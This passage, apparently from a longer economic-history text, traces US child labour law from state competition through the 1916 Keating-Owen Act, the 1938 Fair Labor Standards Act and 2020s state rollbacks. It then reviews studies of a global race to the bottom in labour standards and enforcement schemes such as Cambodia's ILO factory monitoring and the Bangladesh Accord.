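Until 1917 each American state set its own rules on child labour, whereas Britain's Factory Acts covered every mill in the country. The states also traded freely with one another, so they could not tax or keep out cheap goods from other states as a country could with foreign goods. The economic historian Whaples writes that 24 states had a minimum age for factory work by 1900. It was around 14 in the Northeast and Upper Midwest, while most of the South had no minimum.

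### Good states and bad states

Southern cotton mills sold in the same market as older mills in Massachusetts, which had passed its first child labour law in 1837. Schuman (2017), in *History of child labor in the United States*, reports that three-quarters of North Carolina's spinners were under 14 in 1905. That year a bill to raise the state's minimum working age from 12 to 14 for girls and for illiterate children looked likely to pass. The president of the Cotton Manufacturers' Association said that a minimum of 14 would close every mill in the state, and no legislator voted for the bill. Georgia had no legal minimum age and relied on voluntary agreements between mill owners.

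The problem extended beyond cotton and the South. Ohio barred boys under 16 from the glass industry, while neighbouring Pennsylvania and West Virginia didn't. Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana, who introduced the first federal child labour bill in 1906, argued that even if a dozen states enforced good laws, "the business man in the good state would be at a disadvantage".

Massachusetts kept tightening its rules anyway. Shortly before 1912 it cut the maximum week for women and children from 56 hours to 54. Mill owners in Lawrence sped up the machines and reduced pay, and the workers went on strike. As in Lancashire after 1847, workers bore at least part of the cost of the shorter week.

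The claim that competition held back state laws comes largely from people who wanted a federal law. In 1918 the government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that states had repealed good laws and postponed others solely because manufacturers said they couldn't withstand competition from other states. They also said there was much reason to doubt that child labour was really cheaper. Some manufacturers doubted it too. One in Connecticut had replaced 400 children and found that higher productivity and fewer accidents more than covered the extra wages. In a 1906 survey, 63% of employers thought children were of no value to their industry.

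Other evidence suggests that children did save some mills money. According to Schuman, textile mills could hire a child for $2 a week when a man earned $6 or $7. One study of Alabama found that mills with northern owners employed twice as many children as other mills, perhaps because those owners had gone south for cheap labour. Whether or not children saved money, legislators would face opposition to a law that bound only their own state if enough manufacturers believed that rivals gained by using children.

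Despite this pressure, every state had a child labour law of some kind by 1912, although eight still let children under 14 do industrial work. Enforcement was much worse. Federal investigators found employers openly breaking the age limits in every state they visited, and in 1910 Maine had one factory inspector. In Lawrence, a man sold Camella Teoli's father false papers for $4 to show that she was 14. Two weeks after she started work, a machine tore off part of her scalp.

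### The shipping ban of 1916

A state couldn't solve the problem by keeping out goods that children had made. The government's lawyers thought in 1918 that such a ban might be legal, but Massachusetts cloth would still have competed with North Carolina cloth in every other state and at the ports. Only Congress could set a condition for selling goods throughout the national market.

It did so in the Keating-Owen Act of 1916. The text in the National Archives' *Keating-Owen Child Labor Act (1916)* barred a factory from shipping goods to another state or abroad if, in the 30 days before the goods left, it had employed:

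- anyone under 14
- anyone aged 14 or 15 for more than eight hours a day or six days a week, or between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m.

Mines could not employ anyone under 16. The ban applied to everything the factory made, so inspectors did not have to work out which goods children had handled.

The House passed the bill by 343 votes to 46 and the Senate by 52 to 12. Ten of the twelve senators who voted against it were southern Democrats, and the other two were Republicans from Pennsylvania, which had more working children than all the southern states combined. President Woodrow Wilson had thought a federal child labour law unconstitutional but supported this one after an ally warned him that opposing it could lose him votes in that year's election.

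The penalties were light. A first conviction brought a fine of at most $200 and barred further prosecution for goods shipped before the case began. A mill that employed ten children at $2 a week instead of ten men at $6 or $7 saved $40 to $50 a week, enough to cover the maximum fine in four or five weeks. This overstates the saving, since a child presumably did less work than a man. For later convictions, the fine could reach $1,000 and the offender could also be imprisoned for up to three months. An owner would have found prison harder to treat as a business expense.

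The law took effect in September 1917. Southern textile interests had asked Congress to postpone it because the war had created a shortage of workers, but Congress refused. The Children's Bureau, a federal agency, enforced the law with the help of state officials where it trusted them. In five states with inadequate laws, it checked ages itself and issued certificates to 19,696 children. The Bureau's *Administration of the First Federal Child-Labor Law* (1921) describes this enforcement as prompt and effective. The Bureau was assessing its own work, but it also reported that many state officials had found their states' laws easier to enforce once the federal law was in place.

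The Act covered only a small share of working children. Schuman gives an estimate of 150,000 children in the mines, factories and other businesses it covered, and 1,850,000 in home-based businesses, on the streets and in the fields.

### Why the Supreme Court struck it down

The father of two boys who worked in a cotton mill in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued to block the law. In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had exceeded its power to regulate commerce between the states. The majority reasoned that Congress could ban the shipment of lottery tickets or impure food because transporting them helped to cause the harm, whereas cloth was harmless and the children had finished their work before it was shipped.

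The government had argued that competition from child-made goods pushed other states to tolerate child labour. The majority replied that many local laws and conditions gave one state an economic advantage over another, and that the Constitution did not give Congress "a general authority to equalize such conditions". It gave the example of states that limited women's working hours, which might also put their businesses at a disadvantage.

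This reply raises a real difficulty, since almost any difference between states can affect costs, and anyone arguing for the removal of unfair advantages needs a way to tell which ones are unfair. But the ruling left nobody able to protect a state with high standards. Its own legislature couldn't control mills elsewhere, and Congress could no longer close the market to them.

After the ruling, the federal government could still set conditions on what it bought, and officials wrote the Keating-Owen standards into all war contracts. This kept some protection in place for children, but only at firms that supplied the war effort.

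### The tax and the amendment

Congress next tried taxation, which had ended the production of white phosphorus matches a few years earlier. A 1919 law imposed a 10% tax on the net profits of any factory or mine that broke standards much like those of 1916. A mill with profits of $100,000 would owe $10,000 even if it employed only one child under 14, but a mill that made no profit would owe nothing. The tax was therefore weakest against struggling firms, which may have been the most tempted to use children. The match tax had applied to every box, so manufacturers owed it even if they made little profit. The Supreme Court struck down the child labour tax in 1922.

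Reformers then sought a constitutional amendment, and in 1924 Congress sent the states one that would let it regulate or prohibit work by anyone under 18. Three-quarters of the states (36 of 48) had to ratify it, so any 13 could block it. This gave a veto to the states that gained most from having no common rule. Opponents defended states' rights and also called the amendment a communist plot. By 1938 only 28 states had ratified it, according to *1938* (2013), a reprinted survey of that year's child labour news.

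### Industry codes, 1933 to 1935

The Depression made some employers more willing to accept common rules. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, the government suspended antitrust law so that each industry could agree on a code of fair competition. The cotton textile industry produced the first code, which abolished child labour. President Franklin Roosevelt said that after years of fruitless effort "this ancient atrocity went out in a day." The code also set a 40-hour week and minimum pay of $13 a week in the North and $12 in the South.

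*Will the Codes Abolish Child Labor*, an article from the time, reports that all the important child-labour industries that had submitted codes set a minimum age of 16. In return, the codes let employers restrain competition in other ways. High unemployment also helped, because one of the main aims of the 1933 Act, the article notes, was to create jobs, and removing children from work made room for adults.

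The arrangement lasted less than two years. In May 1935 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Congress had unlawfully handed its power to private interests. Grossman's *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938* reports that in 1935 about 40% of government contractors, with 1.5 million workers, paid lower wages or required longer hours than the code standards. The government had to accept the lowest bid, so a contractor that kept to the old standards risked losing the work. During the 1936 campaign a young woman in Massachusetts told Roosevelt in a note that her sewing factory had cut the pay of 200 girls from $11 a week to between $4 and $6.

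These are some of the clearest signs in the American record that competition can weaken a standard. Firms that had recently met the standard stopped within months once it was no longer compulsory. But the Depression would have pushed wages down anyway, and we can't tell from the figures how many contractors abandoned the standard because of a rival's bid. In 1936 Congress required most contractors to pay a prevailing minimum wage, keep to a 40-hour week and employ no boys under 16 or girls under 18.

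### The floor that held

In 1937 the Supreme Court began to uphold laws of this kind, and Roosevelt sent Congress a bill on wages and hours. He added a ban on child labour partly because it was popular and would help the rest of the bill pass. Isador Lubin, the Commissioner of Labor Statistics, testified that cut-throat competition was forcing employers with high standards to exploit their workers in order to survive. He said the bill would set "a plane of competition" far above what firms could maintain without the government.

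Southern congressmen, however, accused northern "monopolists" of using humane language to destroy southern industry. An Indiana congressman asked how canneries in his state could compete with Georgia ones that paid women $4.50 for a week of ten-hour days. Both sides had a point, since a common wage would protect northern firms from cheaper rivals and southern workers who kept their jobs from very low pay. Southern voters seem to have been less hostile than their representatives. In a February 1938 poll, 67% of the country supported the law, and supporters clearly outnumbered opponents even in the South.

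Congress cut the proposed minimum wage from 40 cents an hour to 25 for the first year and added many exemptions before passing the Fair Labor Standards Act in June 1938. The child labour rules followed the design of the 1916 law but went further. Firms that produced goods for other states could not employ anyone under 16 in manufacturing or mining, or anyone under 18 in work that the Children's Bureau found hazardous. They could employ children of 14 and 15 in certain other jobs. Only 11 states already had an age limit of 16. The maximum fine for a wilful breach was $10,000, fifty times the 1916 maximum for a first conviction.

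The wage rules probably discouraged child labour too. A government survey of 449 working children had found a median wage of slightly over $4 a week. At 25 cents an hour, a 44-hour week cost the employer $11. In the industries the Act covered, a firm could no longer save much by choosing a child over an adult, so it had less reason to cheat on the age limit.

In the test case, prosecutors charged a Georgia lumber producer with breaking the wage and hour rules. The producer's lawyer argued that the Act let one part of the country impose its standard of living on another and took away the advantages of "more fortunate localities". In *United States v. Darby* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld the Act and overruled *Hammer*. It accepted Congress's view that interstate commerce should not become an "instrument of competition in the distribution of goods produced under substandard labor conditions".

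The ruling also let Congress regulate production directly. Most factories made their goods before deciding which to send out of state, so a rule covering only those goods would have been almost impossible to enforce.

### Whether the laws reduced child labour

Most of the decline in child labour happened before federal minimum standards were secure. *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor* (Moehling, 1999) reports that the share of children aged 10 to 15 who worked fell by over 75% between 1880 and 1930. Moehling used census samples from 1880, 1900 and 1910 to test whether state age limits for factory work had caused the decline.

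Child labour was falling everywhere, so a fall after a state passed a law doesn't show that the law caused it. Moehling therefore studied laws that set a minimum age of 14 by comparing 13-year-olds, whom they covered, with 14-year-olds, whom they didn't. Suppose that after a state adopted the limit, the share of 13-year-olds at work fell from 20% to 12% and the share of 14-year-olds from 25% to 19% (invented figures). The fall was two points larger for the 13-year-olds. If it was also one point larger for them in states without the limit, only the remaining point looks like an effect of the law. Moehling found that the laws had relatively little effect and contributed little to the long decline in child labour.

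Russo and Feigenbaum (2020), in *Regulating Child Labor*, came to a different conclusion using the complete censuses from 1880 to 1930, apart from 1890. They found that child labour and compulsory schooling laws had large effects, especially in the biggest cities, among immigrants' children, and in families whose parents worked in textiles or other manufacturing. The effects on rural children, white and Black, were mixed. The newer study has an advantage because a small sample can easily miss a change concentrated in a few cities. It also covers two more decades and a second kind of law, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

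The national figures are consistent with both findings. According to Whaples's figures, the share of boys aged 10 to 15 doing farm work fell from 17.6% in 1900 to 4.8% in 1930, a drop of 73%, while the share doing other work fell from 8.5% to 1.6%, a drop of 81%. Factory age limits didn't apply to farms, yet farm work fell almost as fast. Rising incomes and more schooling probably explain much of the decline, though compulsory schooling laws may also have kept some boys from farm work. Lleras-Muney, in *Were Compulsory Attendance and Child Labor Laws Effective?*, found that requiring one more year of school raised educational attainment by about 5% among people who turned 14 between 1915 and 1939.

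The federal law of 1938 was also narrow. Schuman estimates that it covered only about 6% of the 850,000 children then working. It did not cover farms, bowling alleys or messenger services. Its main achievement was to stop manufacturers from gaining an advantage over firms in other states by hiring children, which did not require covering farms or bowling alleys.

A shortage of workers during the Second World War soon tested the federal floor. Many states temporarily lowered their age limits, and the federal government loosened its own rules too. The Secretary of Labor temporarily let some 14- and 15-year-olds work outside school hours in jobs normally closed to them. The number of under-18s at work rose from one million to nearly three million in 1944. Inspectors kept working throughout, and found 4,334 establishments in violation during the law's first five years.

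### State rollbacks in the 2020s

Child labour rose again in the 2020s in sectors such as meat packing and light industry, according to the encyclopedia entry *Child labor in the United States*. Several states proposed or passed laws making it easier to employ minors.

Such laws can't lower the federal minimum. In *Darby* the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that nothing a state does or fails to do can enlarge or diminish Congress's power over interstate commerce. The 1938 Act is still in force, so a company that ships goods between states and puts a 15-year-old on a production line breaks federal law even if its state allows it. Such a law changes what employers may legally do only where the state's rules were stricter than the federal ones or where the federal Act doesn't apply.

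A state can still weaken the federal floor in practice. The Children's Bureau relied heavily on state officials in 1917, and if a state stops checking ages or inspecting workplaces, federal inspectors have more to do. The chance of detection (p in the earlier example) may then fall even though the federal rule has not changed.

The entry links the rise in child labour to a tight labour market, a different pressure from the one southern mills put on Massachusetts. An employer who can't find enough adults may want to hire teenagers even if no competitor in another state does. A shortage of workers also led to the wartime exemptions. Competition between states could add to the pressure if a legislature hopes a larger supply of young workers will attract firms, but the federal minimum limits what the state can legally offer.

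## Statistical tests for a race to the bottom since the 1980s

No equivalent of the US Congress can set minimum labour standards for countries that compete for the same factories and customers. A race to the bottom between these countries would occur only if firms moved to escape regulation and governments set their rules to attract those firms. Researchers have looked for such a race using yearly figures on labour rights in most countries going back to 1985, but their results conflict.

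### Whether cuts spread between countries

Many of these studies use an index that Mosley and Uno (2007) built for *Racing to the Bottom or Climbing to the Top*. It covers 37 kinds of violation of workers' rights to organize, bargain collectively and strike, 21 of them in law and the rest in practice. The index draws on reports from the US State Department, two ILO committees and an international federation of trade unions. It leaves out pay, hours and safety, so a country could lengthen its working day without changing its score.

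*A race to the bottom in labor standards* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) used the index to study 135 countries over 17 years. In its model, a country's score depends on its own circumstances, such as growth and democracy, and on the average score of all the other countries, with larger economies counting for more. An earlier version (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011), which covers 148 countries from 1985 to 2002, estimates that a country would lower its score by 0.41 points if every other country's score fell by one point. A fall of one standard deviation (2.4 points) in the other countries' scores would lower it by about one point, or 3.8% of the average score.

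This estimate implies that the race slows down and stops. Suppose a recession directly lowers every country's score by one point. Each country then lowers its score by another 0.41 points in response to the others, then by 0.41 times that amount, and so on. The total fall is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.41), or about 1.7 points, leaving aside any effects that carry over into later years. Competition would make the original damage about 70% worse, which is serious but far less than a race to the bottom.

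Countries responded more through practice than through written law. A government that wants to attract a factory can stop enforcing its labour code without changing it, which probably draws less criticism from abroad than weakening the law would. In the same data, countries that had ratified the ILO's two main conventions on union rights tended to have better laws but worse practice. The response was strongest among countries whose standards were already weak. Within that group, a one-standard-deviation fall in the other countries' standards lowered a country's score by 5.1%. Among countries with stronger standards, only practice responded, by 0.8%.

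The method shows that countries' labour standards move together, which could also happen if standards were rising. Davies and Vadlamannati call it a race to the bottom because scores fell over the period. Practice scores can also fall because workers have become more willing to report violations, but that wouldn't explain why the laws got worse too.

A more serious problem is that, in any given year, every country faces nearly the same average of other countries' scores, so the estimate comes largely from worldwide changes over time. Davies and Vadlamannati allowed for a steady worldwide trend. When they allowed for each year separately instead, the estimate went from 0.41 to −5.8, which would implausibly mean that a one-point cut elsewhere makes a country raise its own score by almost six points. They attribute this result to the way the average leaves out a country's own score, so that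 countries with strong standards always face a slightly lower average. They also point out that countries with weak and strong standards had similar trends but responded differently, which a shared trend can't easily explain. Even so, the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on how the model accounts for changes over time.

### Dismissal rules in rich countries

In *A race to the bottom*, Olney (2013) tested both conditions for a race by studying rules that protect workers from dismissal in the rich countries of the OECD. He found that American companies invested more where these rules were looser. The effect was small for factories that served the local market and large for factories that made parts for the company's own supply chain. We would expect this difference if the rules influence location, because a company that wants to sell to French customers has a reason to be in France,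 while it can make a component almost anywhere. Olney also found that governments loosened their rules when competing countries did.

However, most of the largest falls in his data were in countries that started with strict rules, and several countries with loose rules tightened them. That looks more like convergence on a middle level than a race to the bottom. European countries were also integrating their economies in the 1990s, and governments may have loosened dismissal rules to encourage hiring at home, whatever their neighbours did.

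There is less evidence outside rich countries that investors look for weak standards, and several studies of union rights have found no such effect. But Davies and Vadlamannati note that a race requires only that politicians believe investors respond to standards. North Carolina's legislators voted down a higher working age in 1905 after the mill owners' warning, without waiting for proof.

### Rivals that export the same goods

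The most careful test of competition between exporters found no race to the bottom. *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, 2022) identified each country's rivals by how closely their exports matched its own, and gave more weight to rivals that exported more. It therefore assumed that labour practices in China put more pressure on Cambodia than the reverse. It looked only at years in which rivals' practices had worsened, because the theory is that countries follow one another down.

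Rival countries can influence each other, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi therefore used only the changes in rivals' practices that they could predict from changes in those rivals' democracy and government ideology. They tested 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and, with a different index, 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. Worse practices among rivals did not predict worse practices at home in either test. The estimates were 0.004 and −0.025, both less than half a standard error from zero. They also looked for a milder effect, in which countries hold back improvements until their rivals improve, and found no sign of it.

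Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi suggest that earlier studies found a race because of how they measured competition. But when they relaxed their own choices one at a time, nearly every version still showed no race. The exception was weak evidence of a race when they sorted exports into only ten broad categories, one of which includes both wood products and steel. Zhiyuan Wang had used those categories in an earlier study that reported a race, so the criticism fits his work well. It applies less to Davies and Vadlamannati, who studied competition for investment, which Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi didn't test. Their second index also has only five levels, so it would miss a small deterioration.

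### Investors and customers

Mosley and Uno's study covered 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. Union rights were better in countries that received more foreign direct investment, where foreign companies buy or build businesses, and worse in countries that traded more relative to the size of their economies.

Im and McLaren (2021), in *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights*, criticize Mosley and Uno's study for ignoring lasting differences between countries and for treating investment as if it were independent of other influences on labor rights. In their example, a new government restricts unions and also cuts company taxes. Investment rises while rights get worse, although neither caused the other. Ignoring this would hide a positive link between investment and rights, so it can't explain why Mosley and Uno found one. But other factors could create a misleading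 positive link, for instance if honest courts both attract investors and protect trade unions.

The kind of foreign business may matter too. Mosley's *Labor Rights and Multinational Production* distinguishes factories that a multinational owns from those of its subcontractors. An owner has a reputation to protect and may want skilled staff who stay. A subcontractor competes mainly on price and can lose the order next season, so it has more reason to neglect labour standards.

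The finding on trade is harder to interpret, because total trade combines trade with a country's rivals and trade with its customers. *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) examined the customers separately, over the same period and for the same number of developing countries. It found that a country's union rights depended on the standards of the countries it exported to rather than on how much it traded overall. Exporters with high-standard customers tended to have better laws, though the link with practice was weaker. Political scientists call this a California effect, because car makers that met California's strict vehicle standards came to meet them elsewhere too. Part of the link may reflect governments' preference for trading with countries like their own.

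If customers can raise labour standards, a change of customers might lower them. *The Shanghai Effect* (Adolph, Quince and Prakash, 2017) tested whether this happened in 49 African countries as they exported more to China between 1985 and 2010. It found that, on average, exporting more to China lowered labour standards slightly. The fall was much larger where China replaced buyers with high standards, such as the European Union. In a newspaper article, Adolph and colleagues add that there was almost no effect where China replaced India or Brazil. *African Exports to China and Labor Rights* (Shinn, 2017) names Mauritania and the Congo as countries where exports to China had risen sharply and the damage to labour standards was substantial.

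This can happen without China wanting lower standards in Africa. The exporter replaces a customer who might have cared how it treated its workers with one who doesn't ask. African exporters don't have to compete with each other for this to happen either, so it is a different process from a race to the bottom, although the effect on workers may be the same.

### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because some use union rights to stand for all labour standards. Messerschmidt and Janz (2020), in *Unravelling the 'race to the bottom' argument*, compared the two main kinds of labour law in up to 75 developing countries from 1982 to 2010. Countries with more foreign investment had better legal protection for unions and strikes, but countries receiving more new foreign investment had weaker laws on working hours, dismissal and contracts.

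Their explanation is that letting workers form a union costs an investor nothing until the workers win something, and it improves the government's reputation abroad, whereas a limit on overtime raises costs at once. Huberman and Meissner found a similar split between cheap and costly laws before 1914. In the 1990s Colombia, Guatemala and Panama all strengthened union rights while loosening the rules on working conditions. The evidence on costly laws is weaker, though, because the estimated effect was smaller than for union rights and the total stock of foreign investment in a country made no detectable difference.

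The table shows how much the questions differ.

| Study | Standard measured | Possible influence | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davies and Vadlamannati | Union rights in law and practice | Other countries' standards | Standards fall together, mainly in practice |
| Olney | Dismissal rules | Competing countries' rules | Countries loosen rules when competitors do |
| Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi | Union rights in practice | Rival exporters' practices | No effect |
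| Mosley and Uno | Union rights in law and practice | Investment and total trade | Better with investment, worse with trade |
| Greenhill and colleagues | Union rights in law and practice | Customers' standards | Exporters resemble their customers, mainly in law |
| Adolph and colleagues | Labour practices | Exports to China | Slight fall on average |
| Messerschmidt and Janz | Laws on unions and on working conditions | Foreign investment | Better union laws, weaker laws on conditions |

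Several of these findings can be true together. A country might pass a union law that pleases its European customers, fail to enforce it because a neighbour is competing for the same investors, and loosen its overtime rules. A study of laws would then show progress, while a study of practice would show decline. Differences in method still matter, and the conflict between Davies and Vadlamannati's findings and those of Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi may persist until somebody applies the stricter method to competition for investment.

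### Poor exporters against each other

*The Race to the Bottom, from the Bottom* (Chau and Kanbur, 2006) models when poorer countries that compete to sell to rich ones would relax their labour standards in response to each other. People in rich countries usually worry about a different problem, that cheap foreign labour will drag down standards at home.

A large exporter has more reason than a small one to adopt a safety rule, because its foreign customers pay part of the cost. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the cost of making a shirt. If a country makes 1% of the world's exported shirts, its rule hardly affects the world price, so its own factories and workers bear nearly the whole dollar. If it makes half of them, the rule reduces supply enough to raise the price by, say, 40 cents, which foreign customers pay.

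Small exporters can weaken this advantage because they produce more when the price rises, which pushes it back down. The larger their combined market share, the less of the cost a large exporter can pass on.

When one large exporter relaxes its standards, it sells more and the price falls. How another large exporter responds depends on the shape of the customers' demand curve. The lower price may make it harder for the second exporter to pass on its own costs, so it relaxes its standards too and a race begins. But the lower price may also make this easier, which gives the second exporter a reason to tighten its standards. Chau and Kanbur conclude in a working-paper version that a race is "possible but not inevitable".

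China and Mexico, both large exporters, compete for the North American market. In *Racing to the bottom*, Chan and Ross use this competition to argue that workers can miss out on the benefits of growth when employers and governments hold on to the advantage of cheap labour.

The number of competing countries also matters. In Im and McLaren's (2023) model, a multinational builds a factory and then bargains with its workers over the surplus. The government sets the strength of the workers' bargaining rights. Stronger rights give workers a larger share but send some companies to other countries. Cheaper transport makes each factory more profitable, which raises the workers' gain from stronger rights and the loss from driving a factory away in the same proportion, so the government has no reason to change its policy. But when a country is one of fifty similar hosts, even a small improvement in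 rights can drive away almost every company, so bargaining rights shrink towards nothing as the number of hosts grows.

Im and McLaren found little evidence in real data that globalization moved labour rights in either direction. Their 2021 draft reports tentative signs that globalization raised standards in countries whose competitors for investment were nearby and lowered them where those competitors were far away, but the effects were small. Real host countries aren't interchangeable because they differ in ports, schools and distance from customers, and this probably protects them from the extreme result in the model.

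### Poverty or competition

Many economists prefer the simpler explanation that poor countries have low labour standards because they are poor. Shorter hours and safer machines cost money, and a family short of food may prefer the money. *Labour Standards and the 'Race to the Bottom'* (Singh, 2004) stresses how hard it is to establish standards in the vast informal sector of developing countries, which includes street traders and tiny workshops. Much of this work faces no foreign competition, so foreign competition can't be the main reason its conditions are bad.

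Poverty and competition could each explain low standards in a poor country that exports shirts, so comparing rich and poor countries can't separate the two explanations. If poverty is the cause, standards should rise with the country's own income and shouldn't react when a rival cuts its standards. If competition is the cause, standards should fall after a rival's cut even when income hasn't changed, and they should fall most in the industries that compete with that rival.

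A study could test this inside one country. Suppose a rival country drops its limit on hours, and the share of people working over 48 hours a week then rises from 40% to 52% in clothing factories and from 35% to 38% in bakeries (invented figures). The bakeries have the same inspectors and national economy but no foreign rivals, so the extra nine percentage points in clothing look like an effect of competition. This could be an underestimate, because bakeries may be able to demand longer hours once the clothing factories do. The national studies can't make this comparison, because their indexes don't score each industry separately.

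Davies and Vadlamannati found that income per person had almost no relation to union rights in their sample, even before controlling for other factors. Poverty therefore does little to explain why some developing countries repress unions and others don't. It probably better explains long hours and child labour, because a poor family can't easily give up a tenth of its income, whereas legalizing strikes costs even a poor government little.

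The two causes can also reinforce each other. A poor country with bad roads and few engineers may have little to offer investors except cheap labour, which pushes it into the kind of competition that Chau and Kanbur describe.

The right remedy depends on whether competition or poverty does more to keep labour standards low. If it is competition, a common rule could raise standards without putting any one exporter at a disadvantage. But if poverty is the main cause, a rule that shuts out a country's goods could cost it the income that would eventually have raised its standards. Singh describes a long stalemate between rich and poor countries over minimum labour standards, and disagreement about the cause probably contributes to it.

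## Standards enforced through buyers, borders and ports

The stalemate between rich and poor countries has kept labour standards almost entirely out of World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. The Strategist's *Can trade agreements be a friend to labour?* (2018) notes a single exception, which lets governments restrict imports of goods made by prisoners. Governments, unions and companies have therefore built schemes that each cover one country, region or industry. Four of these schemes back a labour standard with a reward or penalty, which ILO supervision mostly does not do.

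| Scheme | Who inspects | What a violator can lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cambodian clothing factories, from 1999 | Monitors working for the ILO | Extra export quota (until the end of 2004) and foreign buyers |
| Bangladesh Accord, from 2013 | Engineers working for brands and unions | Orders from all the brands that signed |
| US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, from 2020 | The two governments and, in disputes, a panel | Low tariffs on one workplace's goods |
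| Maritime Labour Convention, in force from 2013 | Port inspectors | Permission to leave port |

### Cambodia's quota bonus

In the 1990s rich countries limited clothing imports by giving each exporting country a quota. Cambodia was a newcomer with no quota to limit its clothing exports, which grew from almost nothing in 1994 to nearly half a billion dollars in 1998. According to Polaski (2005), in *Combining Global and Local Forces*, American textile companies then asked for limits on Cambodian clothing, while American labour groups asked their government to review working conditions in Cambodia. Polaski had helped shape American policy on labour and trade at the State Department, so she wasn't a neutral judge of the result.

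In 1999 the two governments agreed on a deal that gave something to both groups. The United States capped imports of the twelve largest categories of Cambodian clothing, but agreed to raise the caps each year if the factories substantially complied with Cambodian labour law and international labour rights. It granted a bonus of 9% for each year from 2000 to 2002, 12% for 2003 and 18% for 2004.

Cambodian civil servants earned about $28 a month, less than the $45 minimum wage in the clothing factories, and labour inspectors commonly took bribes. The governments therefore asked the ILO to check the factories, though it had never inspected workplaces before. It hired eight Cambodian monitors on good local salaries and gave them a checklist of 156 items. Inspection cost about $2,300 a year per factory, while private audits in the region could cost as much as $10,000.

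The bonus went to Cambodia as a whole, so one bad factory would hardly change the American decision to grant it. The factory's owner could save the cost of complying and still share the extra sales. Polaski's figures imply that these sales came to $56.4 million in 2002, or some $280,000 for each of about 200 factories. At first, factories could refuse to join the programme. In 2001 the Cambodian government restricted export quota to participants, and nearly all the factories joined.

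A factory could join and still change nothing, so after a second inspection the ILO published each factory's name and listed what the owner had and hadn't fixed. Its first report on a group of factories had given only totals. Of the first 121 factories that monitors re-inspected, only 7 had done nothing about problems with pay, but 43 had done nothing about working hours and 30 had done nothing about union rights.

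Employment in the industry rose from about 80,000 in 1998 to 220,000 at the end of 2004, so the inspections evidently didn't drive it away. Nike's return is some evidence that they attracted buyers. The company left Cambodia after a BBC programme showed apparently underage workers at one of its suppliers, and came back after the ILO had started to publish reports. Polaski argues that the inspections attracted buyers because exports of clothing outside the quotas grew by 302% between 1999 and 2002, compared with 45% for clothing under quota. This is weaker evidence, since we would expect exports without a cap to grow faster whatever buyers thought about working conditions.

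### When the bonus and the naming stopped

The quota system and the bonus both ended on 31 December 2004. If factories had complied only to get the bonus, conditions should then have got worse. Robertson (2020), in *Pioneering a New Approach to Improving Working Conditions in Developing Countries*, reports that factories seldom reversed an improvement and that exports to the United States kept growing. But losing the bonus wasn't a severe test, because special limits on Chinese and Vietnamese clothing lasted until 2007 and 2008, and the Cambodian government still required exporters to accept inspection.

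Some improvements may also have paid for themselves. Factories whose compliance improved between their first and second inspections were less likely to close later, although good management might explain both. Buyers don't seem to have paid extra for good conditions. Before the quotas ended, Van Sou Ieng, the president of the manufacturers' association, complained to The Cambodia Daily that buyers still insisted on lower prices.

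In November 2006, after pressure from factories, the programme stopped naming those that broke the rules. Buyers could still obtain the reports. *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance* (Ang, Brown and colleagues, 2012) covers 1,154 inspections from before and after the change. Factories whose main buyer had a public policy on social responsibility kept improving, but more slowly. Compliance declined at the other factories but stayed above its starting level.

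While the programme published names, average compliance rose from 82.5% at first inspections to 84.8% at second inspections. After it stopped, the average rose only from 88.3% to 88.4%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of publicity, because factories that joined later started from a higher level and had less to fix.

The programme went back to publishing names in 2013 and 2014, with a website that showed how every factory did on 21 critical issues, such as unlocked emergency exits and correct bonuses. It also listed the factories with the worst overall records. *Lights On* (Robertson, 2019) found that compliance on the 21 issues improved relative to the rest of the checklist. Average compliance across the whole checklist fell between 2011 and 2017, so some of this relative improvement may have come from managers shifting effort from unpublished items to published ones. The listed factories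 fell further behind the others. Many were small and short of money, so they may have been unable to afford repairs even under public pressure.

The programme was still running in 2026. Kiripost's *Extreme Heat, Occupational Safety Non-Compliance Found in Factories, BFC Report says* reports that 60% of factories inspected in 2025 failed the rules on temperature and ventilation. Progress on such matters was already slow in the earlier data, where average compliance on temperature, ventilation, noise and light was 77.8% at first inspections and 78.8% at fifth inspections.

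Inspectors can also miss a lot. Their visits are supposed to be unannounced, but Human Rights Watch quotes an account of workers being told about one roughly two hours ahead and instructed how to behave. The inspectors have no authority over small subcontractors that don't export directly, where conditions are often worse. They recorded almost perfect compliance on union rights, yet the government used force against garment workers' protests in early 2014. Cambodian unions have since published a report disputing the programme's findings on union rights, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cambodia*.

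### Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building full of clothing factories near Dhaka, collapsed, killing more than 1,000 people. Within weeks two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with clothing brands, most of them European. Over 200 brands eventually joined.

Engineers employed by the Accord inspected the brands' suppliers and published what they found. If a factory refused to make repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it, so the factory couldn't switch to a less careful member. The brands also had to make sure their suppliers could afford the work. A brand that broke these promises could face binding arbitration. The unions brought two such cases, and in 2018 one brand settled for $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

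Ordinary corporate promises are weak partly because each brand would like its rivals to pay for safe factories while it buys from the cheapest supplier, and other brands are poorly placed to punish it. The arbitration clause addressed this by letting the unions, which had no such conflict of interest, enforce the agreement against any brand.

A separate group of 29 companies, including Wal-Mart, Gap and Target, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It also inspected factories and could cut off those that refused repairs, but no union signed its agreement or could take a member to arbitration. By 2018 each programme reported that its factories had fixed more than four-fifths of the hazards it had found. We can't tell from these reports whether the Accord's stronger legal terms made a difference, because the brands chose which programme to join and many factories supplied members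 of both.

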